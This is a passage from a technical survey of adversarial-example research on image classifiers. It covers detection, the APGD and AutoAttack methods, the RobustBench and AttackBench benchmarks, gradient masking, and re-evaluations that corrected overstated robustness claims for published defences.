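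For this detector, larger budgets made attacks easier to catch, and BIM was harder to detect than FGSM when both did similar damage to the classifier. Raising ε thus makes an attack easier for a trained detector to recognise, but it can help the attack get past a detector that relies on processing to remove the perturbation.

A detector's performance also depends on the attacks in its training data. On CIFAR-10, a detector trained at a large ε did poorly at a small ε, while one trained at a small ε did reasonably well at a large ε. A detector trained on BIM also recognised FGSM, but one trained on FGSM did not recognise BIM. This asymmetry between FGSM and BIM nearly vanished on a ten-class subset of ImageNet, where a detector trained on FGSM scored 84% against BIM and one trained on BIM scored 88% against FGSM.

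An attack may be detectable even if a detector fails to catch it. On the ImageNet subset, a detector trained on the weakest setting of an ℓ2 version of BIM did no better than guessing. Another detector, trained on the same attack with three times the budget, scored 78% on the weak version, so the first detector's training had evidently missed a pattern that was there.

### Is detection easier than classification?

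All of these rates come from attacks that weren't designed to evade the detector. An attacker who knows about the detector can search for an image that the model misclassifies and the detector misses, and detectors that do well against fixed attacks often fail against attackers who account for them. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that detecting adversarial examples and classifying them correctly are equivalent tasks if computation is unlimited and the allowed perturbation size changes by a factor of two. Researchers had long assumed that detection must be easier.

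Suppose a detector is robust at ε = 8 for some image. This means that it accepts the clean image and labels it correctly, and that for every perturbation up to 8 it either rejects the image or still gives the right label. A defender can turn it into a classifier that never rejects anything and is robust at ε = 4:

1. Run the detector on the incoming image, which an attacker may have moved by up to 4. If the detector accepts the image, use its label.
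2. If the detector rejects the image, search all images within 4 of it for one that the detector accepts, and use that image's label.

The search always succeeds, because the clean original is within 4 of the perturbed input and the detector accepts it. The search may find another image first, but that image is at most 4 + 4 = 8 from the original, so the detector must label it correctly if it accepts it. Tramèr compares this to error-correcting codes, which can correct half as many errors as they can detect.

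The proof also works in reverse. A classifier robust at ε = 4 gives a detector robust at ε = 8. The detector rejects an image if the classifier gives a different label to any other image within 4 of it. This causes false alarms, because the detector also rejects clean images that lie within 4 of a decision boundary.

Nobody could run either construction exactly on a deep network, because the search covers too many images. Tramèr uses the result to judge whether claims about detectors are plausible. The construction needs no extra training data, and researchers don't know how to make classifiers more robust just by using more computation to classify each image. A claim that a detector reaches 90% robust accuracy at ε = 8 should therefore be as surprising as a claim that a classifier reaches 90% at ε = 4.

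To make the comparison, Tramèr estimated each detector's robust accuracy as at least

$$1 - (\text{false-alarm rate} + \text{miss rate} + \text{error rate on clean images})$$

One CIFAR-10 detector had reported rates of 20%, 19% and 5% at an ℓ2 budget of 4, which implies robust accuracy of at least 56%. The best classifier Tramèr knew of had 10% robust accuracy at a budget of 2. Feature squeezing's results on ImageNet implied at least 67% at an ℓ2 budget of 1, compared with 54% for the best classifier at 0.5. Tramèr examined 14 detectors, and the claims made for 12 of them implied a classifier far better than any then known, though none of their papers mentioned such a breakthrough.

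The claims could still be true, because extra computation might help and classifiers have had time to improve since Tramèr made the comparison. But it is more likely that the original attacks were too weak, since most of the detectors had faced only fixed attacks and later tests broke many of them. One detector's tests on MNIST allowed perturbations larger than the average distance between a digit and the nearest image of a different digit. With perturbations that large, an attacker could replace a 3 with a real 8, which no detector should be able to flag.

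Robustness figures that are proven mathematically don't depend on the choice of attack. On CIFAR-10, the best proven detector that Tramèr cites had 37% robust accuracy at ε = 8/255, and the best proven classifier had 39% at 4/255. At twice those budgets, the figures were 32% and 33%. The option to reject suspicious images thus seems to let a model withstand about twice the ε at similar robust accuracy. A tester can therefore compare a new detector's claimed robust accuracy with that of the best robust classifiers at half the ε.

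## Benchmarks that give every attack the same computation

Papers that propose a new attack nearly always report that it beats older ones, but readers can rarely compare results across papers. Cinà and colleagues give three reasons. Researchers choose different models and measures of success. They often take older attacks from public libraries whose developers never checked the code against the original. They also let some attacks use far more computation than others.

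Limiting the number of steps doesn't make the computation equal, because some attacks use several restarts by default and others use extra queries to search for their best settings. Earlier, Doldo and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion from Croce and Hein about whether plain PGD is stronger than APGD, and the two groups used different models and code.

RobustBench deals with this by applying one fixed set of attacks to many models. AttackBench applies one query limit to many attacks.

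### How APGD adjusts itself

Croce and Hein designed APGD so that a tester chooses only the number of steps. It begins with steps of size 2ε and reviews its progress at fixed checkpoints. In a 100-step run these come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size at a checkpoint if either of these conditions holds:

- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the previous checkpoint raised the loss.
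- The step size did not change at the previous checkpoint, and the best loss has not improved since then.

The second condition catches cycles. An attack that repeatedly raises the loss for three steps and loses the gain on the fourth would always pass the first test. If APGD halves the step size at all eight checkpoints, the last step has size ε/128.

The checkpoints scale with the length of the run, so a longer run keeps its large steps for longer. Croce and Hein found that the loss in a longer run rises more slowly at first but ends higher. A tester therefore can't treat the first 100 steps of a 1,000-step run as a 100-step run.

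APGD also has momentum, though of a different kind from MI-FGSM's. If z is the image that an ordinary PGD step would reach, the next image is

$$x_{k+1} = \Pi\big(x_k + 0.75\,(z_{k+1}-x_k) + 0.25\,(x_k - x_{k-1})\big)$$

This update adds three-quarters of the new step to a quarter of the last move. Ignoring projection, each move's influence shrinks by a factor of four with every later step. APGD can therefore respond to a reversal in the gradient's direction much sooner than MI-FGSM with μ = 1.

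The last ingredient is the loss. Cross-entropy and the margin loss both change if someone multiplies all the logits by a constant. Croce and Hein's difference of logits ratio (DLR) does not:

$$\text{DLR} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i\ne y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

Here z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. The loss is negative while the true class leads and positive once another class overtakes it. Two sets of logits for the same three classes, with the true class first, give these values:

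| Logits | Cross-entropy | Margin loss | DLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 0.41 | −1 | −0.5 |
| 20, 10, 0 | 0.00005 | −10 | −0.5 |

Across the 43 defended models mentioned earlier, APGD left an average robust accuracy of 54.00% with cross-entropy, 49.46% with the margin loss and 48.53% with DLR. The last two averages are close, but on individual models the margin loss did up to 21 points worse than DLR and never more than 5 points better.

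### AutoAttack's four parts

No single attack worked on every model, so Croce and Hein combined four into AutoAttack.

| Part | Method | Computation per image |
|---|---|---|
| APGD with cross-entropy | raises the loss for the true class | one run of 100 steps |
| APGD with targeted DLR | aims at each of the nine likeliest wrong classes | nine runs of 100 steps |
| Targeted FAB | a minimum-norm attack, aimed at the same number of classes | nine runs of 100 steps |
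| Square Attack | tries random changes and keeps those that help, without gradients | up to 5,000 forward passes |

An image counts as robust only if all four parts fail on it. RobustBench runs them in this order and drops each image as soon as one part succeeds, so the number of queries depends on the model. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) reports averages from under 200 queries per image, on models with no robust accuracy, to 7,566 on a model with 77.1% robust accuracy. These averages imply nearly 10,000 queries for an image on which all four parts fail. Square Attack uses about half of them.

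In 2020 Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models from published papers. For 48 of them, it found a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported. The difference exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models and 30 points for eight. For the remaining model, AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of a result from PGD with 200 steps and 180 restarts, which used about 72,000 queries per image.

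Four of these models show why AutoAttack needs several parts. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent. The k-winners-take-all network keeps only the largest activations in each layer, which disrupts its gradients.

| Model | Published | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues, CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | 46.1 | 45.9 | 43.2 | 43.7 | 53.3 | 43.2 |
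| Wong and colleagues, MNIST, ε = 0.3 | 88.8 | 86.7 | 86.3 | 88.3 | 83.1 | 82.9 |
| A failed defence, CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | 31.4 | 89.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 35.8 | 0.0 |
| k-winners-take-all, CIFAR-10, ε = 0.031 | 52.4 | 40.0 | 32.3 | 79.3 | 20.4 | 18.5 |

A tester who ran only APGD with cross-entropy on the failed defence would have measured 89.5% robust accuracy for a model whose actual robust accuracy was zero. Square Attack was the strongest part on all nine MNIST models in the study, although it uses no gradients.

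The targeted version of APGD was the most dependable component. It beat the published evaluation on 45 of the 49 models and was always less than 12 points behind the best component. APGD with cross-entropy beat the published evaluation on only 21 models and was once 89 points behind the best component.

Croce and Hein also tested randomised defences, which can give different answers to the same image. They averaged 20 gradients at every APGD step to smooth out the randomness. All nine results were below the published figures, seven of them by more than 10 points.

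### RobustBench and its current leader

RobustBench publishes AutoAttack scores under fixed budgets. To keep those scores reliable, Croce and colleagues exclude models whose gradients are generally zero, models that behave randomly, and models that solve an optimisation problem each time they classify an image. In their view, these features usually obstruct gradient-based attacks without adding much robustness. The ranking therefore leaves out many proposed defences, and a missing model may be weak or just hard to test.

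AutoAttack can overestimate the robustness of even a permitted model. The software prints a warning if Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points after the gradient-based attacks have finished, since a gradient-free attack should normally find few adversarial examples that they missed. On the k-winners-take-all network, Square Attack lowered it by more than 10 points. When Croce and colleagues then ran Square Attack with 30 restarts instead of one, robust accuracy fell from 18.5% to 7.4%. If an external attack finds a lower robust accuracy than AutoAttack did, RobustBench lists both figures.

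In 2021 the leading CIFAR-10 model had 66.56% robust accuracy under ℓ∞ at ε = 8/255. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that by July 2026 the leader, a very large convolutional network called MeanSparse WideResNet-94-16, had 75.28% at the same budget and 93.6% accuracy on clean images. Most other entries have much lower robust accuracy.

| Dataset | Norm and ε | Models | Average clean accuracy | Average robust accuracy |
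|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% |

The CIFAR-10 entries under ℓ∞ date from 2018 to 2024, so newer models may be stronger than the listed leader.

Researchers still alter the standard test. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) omits FAB as too weak to matter and uses a quarter of the test images, and its scores are about half a point higher than RobustBench's. A random sample of 2,500 images can easily shift a score by that much. The changes are harmless when every model in a comparison is tested the same way, but half a point can change a model's rank when one score comes from the paper and the other from the leaderboard.

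### Scoring an attack over every budget

RobustBench ranks models at one ε. To rank attacks, Cinà and colleagues use the whole robustness curve, which plots robust accuracy against ε. A stronger attack pushes the curve down sooner, so the area under it is smaller. Areas for different models aren't comparable, because models start from different clean accuracies and fail at different distances. AttackBench therefore compares each attack with an imaginary best attack that takes, for every image, the smallest successful perturbation found by any of the tested attacks:

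$$\text{optimality} = \frac{\rho(0)\,\varepsilon_0 - A_{\text{attack}}}{\rho(0)\,\varepsilon_0 - A_{\text{best}}}$$

ρ(0) is clean accuracy, A is the area under a curve, and ε₀ is the budget at which the best attack has fooled the model on every image. (The formula printed in *AttackBench* has ρ(ε₀) instead of ρ(0), but that is zero by definition.) An attack scores 100% if it matches the best result on every image and 0% if it finds nothing within ε₀.

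Suppose that a model classifies four images correctly, and two attacks find errors at these ℓ∞ distances on the 0–255 scale:

| Image | Attack A | Attack B | Better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| 4 | 10 | 8 | 8 |

At ε = 3, B fools the model on two images and A on one. At ε = 6, A fools it on three and B on two. At ε = 8, B fools it on four and A on three. A paper that tested only one ε could therefore rank either attack first, depending on the value it chose.

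In the combined results, no image is still classified correctly at ε₀ = 8. The area under each curve up to that point equals the average distance, with A's distance of 10 counted as 8. This gives 5 for A, 5.5 for B and 4.75 for the best attack. With a clean accuracy of 1, A scores (8 − 5)/(8 − 4.75), or 92%, and B scores 77%.

If a third attack finds errors at distances 2, 2, 4 and 5, the best curve reaches zero at ε₀ = 5 and has an area of 3.25. A and B both have an area of 4 up to that point, so each now scores (5 − 4)/(5 − 3.25), or 57%. Both scores have dropped and A no longer leads, although neither attack has changed. Optimality measures how close an attack comes to the best attack included, so even a score of 100% does not show that it found the smallest possible perturbations.

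### FGSM, BIM, PGD and APGD under one limit

AttackBench covers 102 implementations of about twenty attacks, taken from six software libraries and the original researchers' code. Cinà and colleagues ran them on five CIFAR-10 models and a selection of them on four ImageNet models, with a limit of 2,000 queries per image. They wrapped each model in a counter that also saves the best perturbation found. Once an attack has used up its queries, the counter returns correct predictions and zero gradients, so the attack can make no more progress.

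FGSM, BIM and PGD need a value of ε, so AttackBench runs them repeatedly to find the smallest value that works. Under ℓ∞, the search starts at 1/255, doubles ε after a failure or halves it after a success, and then narrows the range. An iterative attack tries ten values, so its score comes from ten runs of about 100 steps each rather than one run of 1,000.

The table gives optimality scores on CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞. The masked-gradient model is another k-winners-take-all network, and the times are for the slowest of the five models.

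| Attack | Library | Average score | Masked-gradient model | Average of the other four | Queries | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | TorchAttacks | 62.9 | 51.8 | 65.7 | 60 | 7.9 |
| PGD | AdvLib | 93.2 | 81.9 | 96.1 | 1,990 | 281.8 |
| BIM | Foolbox | 94.6 | 83.5 | 97.5 | 1,988 | 692.3 |
| APGD | original code | 97.5 | 93.2 | 98.6 | 1,530 | 711.5 |

FGSM used 3% of its query limit because it can't use more, so the benchmark doesn't compare it with PGD at equal computation. The 30-point gap between them shows the effect of about 1,900 additional queries. FGSM scored highest, 84.1, on a network trained for provable robustness, possibly because such training keeps the loss closer to linear.

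With enough steps, BIM, which dates from 2016, is nearly as good as the more elaborate APGD on models without masked gradients. It trails APGD by 2.9 points on average, but by only 1.1 when the one masked-gradient model is left out. On the ImageNet models, one undefended and three adversarially trained, BIM scored 98 and APGD from AdvLib scored 97. A version of APGD that targets several wrong classes in turn scored 99.2.

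BIM's small lead over PGD is weak evidence against random starts, because the two rows come from different libraries. Foolbox's PGD averaged 91.2, which widens the gap, but AttackBench kept every attack's default settings, which may include different step sizes. AttackBench has no result for MI-FGSM, so it doesn't show what MI-FGSM's form of momentum contributes in a white-box test with equal computation.

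The run times reflect the software more than the attacks. BIM took almost two and a half times as long as PGD for nearly the same number of queries. When Cinà and colleagues attacked one image at a time instead of in batches of 128, BIM, PGD and APGD all took about ten seconds. The search soon needs a different ε for each image in a batch, which only AdvLib can handle. On the same model, FGSM took 7.9 seconds in TorchAttacks and about 24 seconds in four other libraries.

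### When the code matters more than the algorithm

Averaging AttackBench's five CIFAR-10 results for each library gives a range of scores under ℓ∞ for what is nominally the same attack.

| Library | PGD | APGD |
|---|---|---|
| Original code | not tested | 97.5 |
| AdvLib | 93.2 | 96.2 |
| Foolbox | 91.2 | not tested |
| TorchAttacks | 89.4 | failed |
| DeepRobust | 89.1 | not tested |
| Adversarial Robustness Toolbox | 88.2 | 77.5 |

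Changing the library can lower APGD's score by 20 points, whereas replacing APGD with BIM lowers it by three. The gap between libraries is wider under ℓ1, which limits the sum of all the changes, with APGD scoring 90.9 in its original code and about 26 in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox.

Cinà and colleagues traced the ℓ1 difference to restarts. The Toolbox runs APGD from five starting points by default, while the original code uses one. If each run takes 200 queries, a limit of 2,000 allows ten values of ε with one start but only two with five. The ℓ1 search begins at ε = 10. With five starts, an attack that succeeds at 10 and then at 5 has no queries left to try smaller values, even if a perturbation of size 1 would have been enough.

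The search therefore partly explains the Toolbox's low score. A tester who needs robust accuracy at one fixed ε would benefit from the extra restarts, or at worst lose only time. Restarts may not explain the whole ℓ1 gap, because the higher-scoring attack is a version of APGD that its designers adapted specifically to that norm.

The loss function may explain part of another large gap. On ImageNet under ℓ∞, APGD scored 97 in AdvLib, which uses DLR by default, and 39.1 in the original code, which used cross-entropy. Cinà and colleagues point to the difference in loss, but it can hardly be the only cause, because the same two versions came within 1.3 points of each other on CIFAR-10, and Foolbox's BIM, which also uses cross-entropy, scored 98 on ImageNet.

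In the main CIFAR-10 tests, TorchAttacks' APGD stopped after one forward pass per image, without computing any gradients. Its 5.2% success rate on the undefended model can only have come from images that the model already misclassified. A tester who missed this failure would have reported robust accuracy of almost 95% for a model with no defence. The same code worked well when Cinà and colleagues gave it one image at a time.

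The problem isn't visible in AttackBench's optimality score. By definition, an attack that finds nothing should score close to zero, but this one scores 66 in the published table, ahead of FGSM's 56 on the same model. The score is therefore safe to use only with the success rate. The four attacks in the main comparison had success rates close to 100%.

### Choosing attacks for a fixed number of queries

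No attack in AttackBench reached 100% optimality for any norm, so a combination should do better than any one of them. Scionis and colleagues searched for the best combinations under limits of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image. They collected 30 defended models, 20 for CIFAR-10 and ten for ImageNet, then used 17 to build the combinations and kept the other 13 for testing. Their algorithm starts with no attacks and, in each round, gives more queries to whichever attack raises average optimality most per added query.

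The pool consists of minimum-norm attacks, which give a whole robustness curve in one run. One is a version of APGD that shrinks ε after a success and expands it after a failure. Adjusting ε this way avoids AttackBench's repeated searches and makes restarts worthwhile again. Under ℓ∞, the algorithm assigned 1,800 of the first 4,000 queries to restarts, and 8,700 of the 12,000 in the largest combination.

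The next table compares the 12,000-query combinations with AutoAttack on the 13 held-out models, over the whole curve and at the standard ε for each norm and dataset.

| Norm | As good or better over the whole curve | As good or better at the standard ε | Average robust accuracy at the standard ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 | 0.6 points below AutoAttack's |
| ℓ2 | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 1.5 points below |
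| ℓ∞ | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 | 0.2 points above |

Under ℓ∞, the norm that most of this research uses, AutoAttack is still slightly stronger than the combination at the budgets people run it with. It also used fewer queries, about 5,100 per image on average, but these give a result at only one ε, while the combination's 12,000 queries give the entire curve across ε.

The ten whole-curve wins out of 13 under ℓ∞ are less impressive than they seem. Most scores on both sides lie between 98% and 100%. Scionis and colleagues ran AutoAttack at ten values of ε and interpolated linearly between the results, which could introduce errors as large as some of the differences between scores. They also measured optimality against the best results of their own pool of attacks, which excludes two of AutoAttack's four parts. Their score is therefore relative, like AttackBench's, and they acknowledge that a pool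 of only gradient-based attacks can't fairly test models with masked gradients.

Under ℓ∞, raising the number of queries from 4,000 to 12,000 increased average optimality on the held-out models only from 99.29% to 99.57%. Scionis and colleagues therefore suggest testing a new model with the smallest combination first. If the new model's curve already lies below an established model's 12,000-query curve, they reject the new model, since more queries can only lower its curve. This saves two-thirds of the computation, but the established model's curve is also only an upper estimate, so a better attack might lower it and reverse the order.

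### Rankings that change with ε

The same study recalculated AutoAttack's ranking of the models at a range of budgets. On CIFAR-10 under ℓ2, 17 of the 20 models moved by at least five places. On ImageNet under ℓ∞, all ten moved by at least two.

Model rankings are bound to change somewhat at small budgets, because the ranking at ε = 0 depends only on clean accuracy, and many robust models have lower clean accuracy in exchange for resistance to larger perturbations. Under ℓ∞, Scionis and colleagues found only one pair of models whose curves crossed beyond the standard budget. A ranking at 8/255 therefore seems to hold fairly well at larger ℓ∞ budgets, but not necessarily at 2/255.

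Testing only at the standard ℓ2 budget can hide how models compare at larger budgets. One CIFAR-10 model in the study was trained against ℓ∞ attacks, and another against ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks. Under AutoAttack at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, the first had 71.1% robust accuracy and the second had 58.9%. The second model overtakes the first at larger budgets, and the area under its full curve of robust accuracy against budget is slightly greater.

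Scionis and colleagues propose ranking models by this area, divided by the area for a hypothetical model that resists attacks on each image as well as the best model in the pool does on that image. The broadly trained model then scores 60.4% and the other 59.5%. This method avoids choosing a single ε, but it gives large, plainly visible perturbations as much weight as faint ones, which is also a choice. A tester who knows which budgets matter in practice would learn more from the part of the curve that covers them.

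Models also need to be ranked by this score separately for each norm. The model that ranked first on CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞ was 16th of 20 under ℓ2, and the one that ranked first under ℓ1 was 16th under ℓ∞.

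## Corrected robustness claims and comparisons with mathematical proof

Benchmarks can rank attacks and models, but they can't show how many adversarial examples all the tested attacks missed. Anyone can confirm a successful attack with one forward pass, but a failed attack shows only that this search found nothing. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, point out that an attacker needs only one method that works, while a defender has to show that none does.

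### Why attacks give only an upper bound

A model's accuracy under attack is therefore an upper bound on its true robust accuracy. A lower bound requires a proof that no allowed perturbation causes an error. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) puts the two bounds together:

$$\text{share proven robust} \;\le\; \text{true robust accuracy} \;\le\; \text{accuracy under attack}$$

Suppose a model gets 25 of 100 images wrong under attack, and a proof method certifies 60 of the others as robust. True robust accuracy is then between 60% and 75%, with 15 images undecided. A better attack could lower the upper bound, and a better proof method could raise the lower bound. Most published figures are upper bounds without a certified lower bound, so later tests on the same model, images and perturbation budget can only lower them.

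### How gradient masking defeats FGSM and PGD

Gradient masking is a common reason for large overestimates of robustness. Athalye and colleagues studied defences whose design causes it and developed ways to get around it.

Some defences process the image with a component that has no useful gradient. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Raising the pixel to 0.69 leaves the code unchanged, so the gradient is zero and FGSM and PGD do not change the pixel. At 0.71 the code becomes 1111111000, which may change the prediction, but the zero gradient does not reflect this. The attacks also leave pixels unchanged when the network is so confident that the computer rounds the gradient to zero.

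Athalye and colleagues get past such components with Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). The forward pass runs the real defence, but the backward pass replaces the troublesome component with a smooth approximation. If a defence g cleans up an image and returns nearly the same image, the attacker can treat g as if it did nothing:

$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \approx \nabla_u f(u)\Big|_{u=g(x)}$$

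Each step is slightly wrong, so the attack often needs more steps. Using the approximation in the forward pass as well works much worse or not at all, because the attack no longer runs against the real defence.

Other defences add randomness, for example by resizing the image by a random amount before classifying it. The gradient then changes each time the attacker computes it. Suppose a pixel's average gradient is 0.1 and the defence adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. A single gradient has the right sign only 54% of the time, but the average of 100 gradients has it 84% of the time. This averaging is called Expectation over Transformation, and in this example it requires 100 gradient computations per step instead of one.

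Finally, a defence may process the image through a long series of steps, and backpropagation multiplies their effects on the gradient. If each of 100 steps shrinks the gradient by a tenth, about 0.00003 of it remains, and if each enlarges it by a tenth, it grows nearly 14,000-fold. The attacker can avoid backpropagating through these steps by searching only among images that the defence would leave unchanged, or can approximate the steps with BPDA.

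### Re-testing published defences

Athalye and colleagues examined the nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly. The table gives results for defences whose original papers reported a clear result. The attacks on input transformations had an ℓ2 limit, and the others had an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031, or about 8/255.

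| Defence | Dataset | Accuracy originally reported | Accuracy after re-testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| Input transformations | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend (repairs the image with a generative model) | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |

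The thermometer paper already contained evidence of the problem. Its model was 80% accurate under the white-box attack but only 67% accurate on examples transferred from another model. The corrected 30% is also well below the 47% that Athalye and colleagues measured for Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network, which has no thermometer encoding. Combining the encoding with adversarial training did worse because the designers had trained the network against an attack that the encoding obstructed.

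The two defences without masked gradients both used adversarial training, and Athalye and colleagues couldn't lower the accuracy claimed for either.

By 2020, nearly all defence papers included attacks tailored to the defence. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, re-tested thirteen such defences from leading conferences and defeated all of them. They chose the thirteen to illustrate different ideas, so this is not a random sample, but they did not drop any that proved difficult. These are five of their results on CIFAR-10:

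| Defence | ε (ℓ∞) | Original figure | After re-testing | Main change to the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all, with adversarial training | 8/255 | 50.0% | 0.16% | averages 20,000 gradients per step |
| New training loss | 0.031 | 24% | under 0.5% | uses the defence's own distance measure as the loss |
| Error-correcting codes | 0.031 | 57% | under 5% | removes unstable arithmetic and changes the loss |
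| Ensemble diversity | 0.01 | 48% | 0% | takes larger and more steps, then uses a different method |
| Mixup inference | 8/255 | 57% | 43.9% | computes gradients through the whole defence |

Mixup inference, which blends each image with randomly chosen others before classifying it, kept 43.9% accuracy under attack because its designers applied it to an adversarially trained network. That network had 42.5% accuracy without the blending, so almost none of the remaining robustness came from the new defence. The original test ran several weak attacks and averaged the resulting perturbations. Tramèr and colleagues say it is better to average the gradients during the attack, because averaging the perturbations from several failed attacks rarely produces one that succeeds.

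None of these results required new techniques. Tramèr and colleagues found that testers had mostly reused attacks designed for older defences without adapting them to the new one. They conclude that nobody can fully automate this adaptation. The k-winners-take-all result supports this conclusion, since AutoAttack had left a network with the same kind of defence at 18.5% accuracy.

The adapted attack on that defence took 100 steps, which comes to about four million queries per image. Athalye and colleagues argue that slowing attacks down doesn't make a defence more robust, and that limiting an attacker to fewer than several thousand steps is artificial. This is reasonable for white-box attacks, because an attacker with a copy of the model can run them for as long as necessary. But a tester limited to 2,000 queries may badly overestimate the robustness of an unusual model.

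Few robustness claims get this much scrutiny. Carlini and colleagues estimated in 2019 that for every ten papers proposing new defences, only one re-evaluated existing ones.

### One defence from claim to correction

The ensemble-diversity defence combines several networks and trains them to differ in their predictions for the incorrect classes, so that one perturbation is less likely to fool them all. Its designers tested it with BIM, PGD and a momentum attack, among others, and reported 48.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.01.

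Tramèr and colleagues saw nothing in the design that should mask gradients, but two results looked odd. At ε = 0.02, the ensemble appeared more robust than a leading adversarially trained model. BIM also tended to beat PGD, although the two differ only in their starting points. All three attacks had taken ten steps of ε/10, which was too little total movement to recover from a bad starting point. This probably explains why the random start weakened PGD.

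Tramèr and colleagues then strengthened the attack in stages. The query counts follow from two queries per step.

| Attack | Queries per image | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original settings, ten steps | 20 | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 20 | 26% |
| 50 steps | 100 | 20% |
| 250 steps | 500 | 10% |
| 250 steps, three runs | 1,500 | 7% |
| Brendel & Bethge attack on the remaining images | not comparable | 5% |
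| The same attack, repeated | not comparable | 0% |

Nearly half of the correction came from a larger step size, which used no extra queries. Steps beyond 250 changed nothing, so a tester could reasonably have reported 10%, believing that PGD had converged, although the attack was still missing adversarial examples.

The Brendel & Bethge attack found the rest because it searches from the opposite direction, starting with a misclassified image far from the original and moving along the decision boundary towards the original. Tramèr and colleagues advise testers to add a different kind of attack, such as this one, because BIM, PGD and momentum attacks are so similar that they tend to fail together.

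### Cases since 2025

*Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) describes unintentional gradient masking in classifiers that read marks on ballots. Two of the networks, a small convolutional network and a ResNet-20, looked robust because their gradients were exactly zero during attacks. Many of their outputs were exactly 0 and 1, and the paper attributes the zero gradients to limited arithmetic precision. A modified DLR loss avoided the problem. The standard DLR loss can't be used on a two-class model because it needs a third-highest logit.

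A defence that only appears to work can also survive better attacks. *Keep It Real* (2025) tests defences that compress and reconstruct an image to try to remove the perturbation. One of them, Hyperprior, failed under adapted attacks. Versions that reconstruct more realistic images lost only a little accuracy, and their loss surfaces were no more jagged. However, at ε = 16/255 an attack using approximate gradients sometimes beat PGD using the true ones, a recognised sign of gradient masking, so the realistic versions may be weaker than they seem.

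*Auto-ART* (2026), a review, lists further examples. Earlier tests had computed incorrect gradients through defences that purify images with a diffusion model (a generator that removes noise step by step). The review also finds that no single procedure yet detects masking in all types of system.

Privacy researchers have made the same mistake. Model inversion attacks try to reconstruct training images from a trained model, and some defences work by changing the gradients these attacks use. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) found that researchers had kept testing such defences with fixed attacks and settings, and that simple adaptations to the attacks recovered substantially more private information.

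### Checks for a failing attack

Many of these errors produce signs that a tester can look for. The following checks come from Athalye and colleagues and from the 2019 guidelines by Carlini and colleagues.

| Check | Expected result | Likely problem otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Compare one step with many | many steps cause more errors | the iterative attack is stuck or has a poor step size |
| Compare white-box attacks with transfer and gradient-free ones | white-box attacks cause more errors | masked gradients |
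| Double the number of steps | accuracy hardly changes | the attack stopped too early |
| Increase ε | accuracy never rises | the attack overshoots, or the model has overfitted to one ε |
| Use a very large ε | accuracy falls to zero | the attack doesn't work on this model |
| Try many random perturbations | they find no errors that the attack missed | masked gradients or a faulty attack |

It is best to compare attacks image by image, because a white-box attack may cause more errors overall and still miss images on which a transfer attack succeeds. The tester can look for a fault by examining those images.

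The number of steps that an attack needs varies greatly. Carlini and colleagues say that white-box attacks at ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet generally converge within 100 or 1,000 steps of one brightness level each. They also cite a case that needed a million steps. They suggest trying at least 10,000 random perturbations per image.

The check with a very large ε is especially useful because the tester knows the right answer in advance. Once ε reaches 0.5 on the 0–1 scale, the attacker can turn every image into the same flat grey, which limits robust accuracy to 10% with ten equally common classes. The 70% at ε = 0.7 that Mądry and colleagues criticised was therefore impossible. At ε = 1 the attacker can replace the image with any other, so robust accuracy must be zero for any model that ever predicts more than one class.

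The paper proposing the error-correcting-codes defence reported nearly 40% accuracy at ε = 0.5, which fails this check. The designers took the steep fall in accuracy up to that point as evidence against gradient masking, but missed that accuracy had to fall further. Tramèr and colleagues traced the fault to a sequence of exponentials and logarithms that should nearly cancel out but made the gradients numerically unstable. Removing these operations and changing the loss lowered accuracy at ε = 0.031 from 57% to under 20%. Targeting each wrong class from five random starts, and keeping any adversarial example found along the way, lowered it to below 5%.

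Two further checks from the guidelines help to locate a fault. If a defence is random, the tester can fix the random choices and confirm that the attack then succeeds. If a defence has several parts, the tester can remove the ones meant to provide security and attack what is left. If the attack still fails, the cause is probably unrelated to the defence.

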